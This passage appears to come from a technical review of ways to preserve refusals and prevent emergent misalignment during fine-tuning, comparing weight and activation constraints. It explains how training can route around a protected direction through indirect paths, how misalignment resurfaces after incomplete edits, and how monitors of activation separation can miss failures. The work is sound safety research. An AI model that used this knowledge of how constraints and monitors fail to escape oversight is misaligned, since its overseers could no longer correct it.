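A weight update can avoid a direction completely and still cause the activations to move along it. Suppose that u is the direction a researcher wants to protect and v is a perpendicular direction. Fine-tuning changes an earlier layer so that, for some input, it adds 0.5v to the residual stream. A later layer, which is frozen, already responds to v by adding 2u for every unit of v. The total shift is then

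0.5v + 2 × 0.5u = 0.5v + 1.0u.

The activation has moved 1.0 along u, although no weight update wrote along u and the energy ratio is zero. The table shows what different interventions would do.

| Intervention | Final shift along u |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 |
| Remove u from the earlier layer's update | 1.0 |
| Remove u from the activations before the later layer | 1.0 |
| Remove u from the activations after the later layer | 0 |
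| Remove u from everything both layers write | 0 |
| Remove u + 2v from the earlier layer's update | 0 |

An activation projection in the right place also changes which weight updates lower the training loss. If it always removes the later layer's output along u, writing along v can no longer lower the loss through u. Removing u from the update blocks only the direct route and leaves the indirect route through v just as effective. This would explain Nadaf's results, but the experiments did not trace which route training took. The persona directions may also differ in the layers where Nadaf did not measure them, in which case the gradient filter would have protected the wrong directions there.

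The third row shows that activation projections can fail for a similar reason. Nadaf's last projection was at layer 30, so the 18 layers after it could have rebuilt the persona component from other directions. The results suggest that they did not rebuild much of it.

Weight edits can match activation projections if they cover enough of the model. Arditi and colleagues deleted the refusal direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream. In the example, deleting u in the same way also removes the later layer's response to v, even though fine-tuning never changed that layer.

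A narrower solution is to find which earlier changes would end up along u. Any change w to the earlier layer's output contributes (u + 2v)ᵀw along u after the later layer, so the update needs to be perpendicular to u + 2v. Projecting 0.5v this way leaves −0.2u + 0.1v. The later layer then adds 0.2u, which cancels the −0.2u.

In a real model, researchers could find the corresponding weight directions by calculating the gradient of the activation's component along u with respect to the weights. Nadaf calls this the functional pullback and estimates that it would take one backward pass per prompt, but has not implemented it. The directions would vary between prompts because real layers are non-linear, so a fixed subspace could only approximate them.

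### Three edits after training

Nadaf also tried three weight edits without further training. Each edit took directions found in activations and removed them from the outputs of weight matrices, but none had the desired effect.

The first edit tested whether a misaligned disposition can be separated from the ability to portray a villain. Nadaf found a direction for each in the original model, subtracted the villain component from the disposition direction, and deleted the remainder from six matrices. The model's preference for misaligned answers fell by 0.23 units of log-probability, and its ability to portray villains fell by 0.46. The difference between these drops was not statistically significant, so there was no evidence that the edit was selective.

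The second edit removed the persona component from the weight updates of three published misaligned models. This did not reliably reduce misalignment more than it reduced the narrow behaviour in any of them. The component made up about 0.3% of the weight change, close to the 0.23% that 12 random directions out of 5,120 would account for. An energy ratio based on these directions would therefore have shown almost nothing unusual, even though the models were clearly misaligned.

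For the third edit, Nadaf deleted the persona subspace from six matrices of the original model, then added the strongest persona direction back to the activations in increasing doses. Misaligned answers started to become noticeably more likely at the same dose in both the edited and unedited models, but the edited model responded about 21% more strongly to further increases. When Nadaf extracted the persona subspace again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay within the subspace the edit was supposed to delete.

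Nadaf concludes that the edit suppressed the disposition without removing it, but the test was unlikely to give a different result. The edit stopped six matrices from writing along the persona directions but didn't change the later layers that read those directions. Adding the direction manually bypasses the edited matrices. The subspace was also likely to reappear, because 90 other matrices write to the same residual stream. The experiment shows that this edit was incomplete, but it provides little evidence about whether a more complete edit would work.

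All three tests measured only how the edits changed the probabilities of fixed answers, without sampling any answers, and in two of them the model was not misaligned before the edit. The paper is also inconsistent about whether a trigger prompt restored misalignment in the third model. The main text reports that misalignment crossed the chosen threshold, but the appendix reports that it did not.

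### Blocking a subspace built from weights

A subspace taken from weights should be a better guide to where fine-tuning changes the weights. Nadaf built one from the eight main output directions shared by the weight updates of the three published misaligned models. In a new fine-tuning run, 17.1% of the update's energy lay in this subspace, about a hundred times the 0.16% expected by chance. Nadaf then repeated the run with these directions removed from the gradient at every step, which lowered the share to 0.08%.

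The effect on behaviour was small. The table gives the change in the model's average preference for misaligned answers, in log-probability, and its score for portraying bad characters on request.

| Directions blocked | Change in preference for misaligned answers | Ability to portray bad characters |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.31 |
| Eight directions from misaligned models | −0.54 | 3.50 |
| Eight random directions | −0.15 | 9.56 |

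For comparison, the full updates of the published misaligned models raised this preference by about 30 units. The share of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. The drop in preference was not quite significant when Nadaf treated each distinct question as one observation (p = 0.052), and there was only one training run of each kind.

In this model, the share of an update in a subspace was a poor guide to the subspace's importance, which is relevant to every method that uses energy ratios. The weight subspace held far more of the update than chance would predict. Blocking it almost completely removed that part of the update, but most of the misalignment remained. Training could reach much the same behaviour by changing weights outside the subspace. The persona subspace from the activations held almost none of the weight change, yet removing it from the activations prevented misalignment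 altogether.

### What the first gradient predicts

Nadaf also used weight gradients to make a forecast from the first training step. For each question in a set unrelated to the training data, Nadaf took the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned answer of similar length. The gradient of this difference shows which weight changes would favour the misaligned answer. The dot product of the gradient and the first weight update gives the prediction for that question.

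Across 75 groups of questions, these predictions had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with the changes Nadaf measured during 375 steps of training. They worked about as well for insecure code as for a control dataset with the same code, in which the user asks for insecure code for teaching purposes. Betley and colleagues had found that this framing largely prevents emergent misalignment.

However, the forecast mainly identifies questions on which the model's answers change easily, whatever the training data. In 69% of the question groups, a first training step on insecure code favoured misaligned answers more than a first step on the teaching version did, but the average difference was only about 7% of the effect the two shared. A first step on harmless chat favoured misaligned answers even more, so a developer who ranked datasets by this measure would have considered the chat data the most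 dangerous.

The models' answers did not confirm the small difference between the two coding datasets. After fine-tuning on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after fine-tuning on the teaching version, the reverse of the expected order. The finished updates of the published misaligned models also lay five to seven times less along the predicted direction than a first training step on insecure code did. The first gradient predicts well which answers will shift, but it does not identify which dataset will make a model unsafe.

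### Constraining weights and activations together

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models via Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints*, argue that neither kind of constraint is enough alone. For a layer with weights W₀ and input activation h₀, followed by a non-linear function f, they approximate the change in the output as

Δy ≈ f′(W₀h₀) ⊙ (W₀Δh + ΔWh₀).

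The first term comes from the change in the layer's input and the second from the change in its weights. The paper describes these as independent sources of safety loss and concludes that a method must limit both.

The formula is correct as an approximation for one layer, but the sources are not independent in the whole network. For a fixed input, the first layer receives the same activation before and after fine-tuning, so any later Δh must come from a weight change in an earlier layer. In the earlier example, the frozen layer has ΔW = 0 and its output shift comes entirely from W₀Δh, but that Δh exists only because fine-tuning changed the layer before it.

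Activations can still drift under weight constraints that miss some matrices or are only approximate. In CWAC, the method Peng and colleagues propose, the weight constraint is a null-space projection built from harmful prompts. It covers only the second stage of feed-forward blocks, while training changes the rest of the model too. The activation constraint can therefore limit changes caused by matrices that the projection doesn't cover. An exact projection on every trained matrix would make the activation constraint unnecessary for the prompts used to build it.

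The argument against using activation constraints alone is stronger. Keeping activations stable on a chosen set of harmful prompts does not guarantee that they stay stable on others. But the weight projection has the same weakness, because it also depends on recorded prompts.

For the activation constraint, Peng and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and selected 100 features that are important for refusals. During fine-tuning, they ran additional harmful prompts through the model and penalised changes in these features:

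L = L_task + λ × (average squared change in the features).

The main experiments used 5,000 harmless examples from one of three tasks: sentiment, news topics or mathematics. Each cell gives average accuracy, then the average percentage of answers to harmful prompts that a classifier flagged as unsafe.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | AsFT | CWAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 85.0% / 52.5% | 78.1% / 18.9% | 85.1% / 10.8% |
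| Llama-3-8B | 87.2% / 66.0% | 73.8% / 17.6% | 87.8% / 9.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.8% / 64.5% | 74.3% / 33.7% | 85.6% / 24.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.7% / 42.2% | 86.4% / 29.5% | 91.6% / 10.1% |

CWAC was the safest method on average for every model and lost almost no accuracy. It also did better than the alternatives when the training data contained harmful examples. When half of Llama 2's sentiment data was harmful, CWAC's unsafe rate was 30.8%, compared with 45.8% for AsFT and 82.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. CWAC was less protective at high learning rates, as expected of null-space projection, and its unsafe rate reached 68%.

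Ordinary fine-tuning gave Llama 2 an unusually high accuracy of 70.8% on GSM8K, compared with 24% to 41% in the experiments by Zhang, Djuhera, Kim and their colleagues. This gap makes the results harder to compare with other studies, though different scoring may explain it.

The more relevant experiment tested each constraint separately. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers, averaged here from the published results for the three tasks.

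| Model | Neither | Activations only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2% | 19.6% | 14.5% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.2% | 19.7% | 17.1% | 10.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.8% | 31.9% | 19.2% | 23.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.7% | 20.0% | 17.0% | 10.1% |

The weight constraint protected all four models better than the activation constraint did. Combining the two constraints helped three models but made Mistral less safe than the weight constraint alone, contrary to the paper's claim that both are necessary. On the other three models, the weight constraint alone was also safer than the combination in two of the nine tests.

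The accuracy results are puzzling too. For every model, combining the constraints gave higher accuracy than using either alone or fine-tuning without constraints. In Llama 3, accuracy was 84.4% with no constraint, about 81% with either one and 85.9% with both. An extra constraint can prevent overfitting, but that wouldn't easily explain why each constraint alone lowered accuracy. If the researchers tuned the full method more carefully than its parts, that could explain its higher accuracy and may also account for some of its safety advantage.

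### Why weights won in one study and activations in the other

Peng and colleagues studied refusals and Nadaf studied emergent misalignment, which alone could explain why their results differ. But the constraints also differed in strictness, and in each study the stricter one worked better.

Nadaf's activation projection removed all of the chosen component, while the gradient filter blocked at most 12 output directions and left more than 5,000 unblocked. CWAC's weight projection, like GuardSpace's, acts on the input side, so a matrix can't avoid the constraint by writing its output along v instead of u. CWAC's activation constraint is only a penalty on 100 features, so training can still incur it if the gain on the task is large enough.

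A fair test would apply both kinds of projection to the same trained matrices and compare them at equal performance on a useful task. It would need to include both input-side and output-side weight projections, because Nadaf's results don't cover input-side ones.

### Penalising edits to activations

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, avoid weight updates altogether. They freeze the model's own weights and train small modules that edit the activations at chosen layers. To protect refusals, they first find a few refusal directions in the aligned model, with P as the projector onto the subspace these span. They then penalise the part of each edit that lies inside it:

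L = L_task + λ‖P(h̃ − h)‖²,

where h is the activation before the edit and h̃ the activation after it. Edits outside the subspace carry no penalty.

Most of the comparisons are with LoRA, which differs from the method in too many ways to isolate the effect of the penalty. The best control uses the same editing modules with λ set to zero. It was tested on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which complied with 7% of harmful requests before training.

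| Penalty strength λ | Attack success rate | Performance on useful tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 78.1% |
| 0.01 | 27% | 77.9% |
| 0.05 | 17% | 77.6% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 77.2% |
| 0.2 | 9% | 76.4% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 74.9% |

A moderate penalty prevented most of the damage and lowered performance by about one point. The experiment had no comparison with an equally strong penalty on other directions, so part of the benefit may come from making the edits smaller.

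This penalty has the same loophole as an output-side weight constraint, because it applies to the edit and not to the activations that later layers compute from it. A module can add v without penalty, and a frozen layer can then turn v into u. The good results suggest that this route did little damage here. Indirect routes therefore don't always defeat a constraint, and how much they matter probably depends on the model, the task and the layers involved.

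Asif and Amiri also measured how refusal geometry changed during training. Over 1,000 steps without the penalty, the strength of activations along the original refusal directions fell by 32% while the attack success rate rose from 7% to 41%. They see this as evidence of a close link between the two, but both changed steadily, so the number of steps would have tracked the attack success rate just as closely.

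### Guard models

*When Safety Geometry Collapses* penalises changes in guard models' activations along 32 directions per layer during harmless fine-tuning. The penalty compares the model's current activations with the original ones on a set of harmful and harmless prompts. Unlike RefusalGuard's penalty, it applies to the activations themselves, so it also covers changes that reach a layer indirectly. The paper describes the directions as weighted by Fisher information, but its formula measures how strongly activations lie along each direction, not how sensitive the model's output is to that direction.

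After LoRA training on 2,000 Alpaca examples, the refusal rate of the guard model Granite Guardian fell from 85% to 0% without the penalty and to 75% with it. The test had only 20 harmful prompts, so these rates correspond to 17, 0 and 15 refusals, which the researchers counted by keyword. Without the penalty, the model gave only ambiguous answers and didn't comply with the harmful requests either, so it may have lost the ability to respond sensibly as well as its caution.

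In a second guard model, WildGuard, refusals fell from seven out of 20 to one after fine-tuning, even though the separation between activations for harmful and harmless prompts rose slightly, from 0.97 to 1.01. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning left the distinction intact but disrupted how the model uses it. The same happened in the chat models that Lee and colleagues tested. A monitor that checks only whether the two kinds of prompt remain separate would miss this failure.

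### When activation constraints fail

Other attempts to control activations during training have had mixed results, according to Nadaf's review. Chen and colleagues (2025) penalised movement along trait directions, but the model learned to represent the same traits along other directions. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) penalised internal features linked to misalignment, but the misalignment returned in a second epoch. Nadaf's projection was still effective after two epochs, possibly because training can't restore a component that the projection always removes, whereas it can outweigh a penalty.

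Steering during training can backfire. Drake and Eberstadt pushed a 7-billion-parameter model's activations away from a misaligned persona while they fine-tuned it. Misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, although a random push of the same size lowered it. They suggest that training compensated for the constant push. For example, if a researcher subtracts 1.0 along the persona direction throughout training, the weights may learn to add 1.0 back. When the researcher stops subtracting, the learned addition remains and the model is more misaligned than before. Projection avoids this problem because it sets the component to zero whatever the weights add, so they cannot compensate by adding more.
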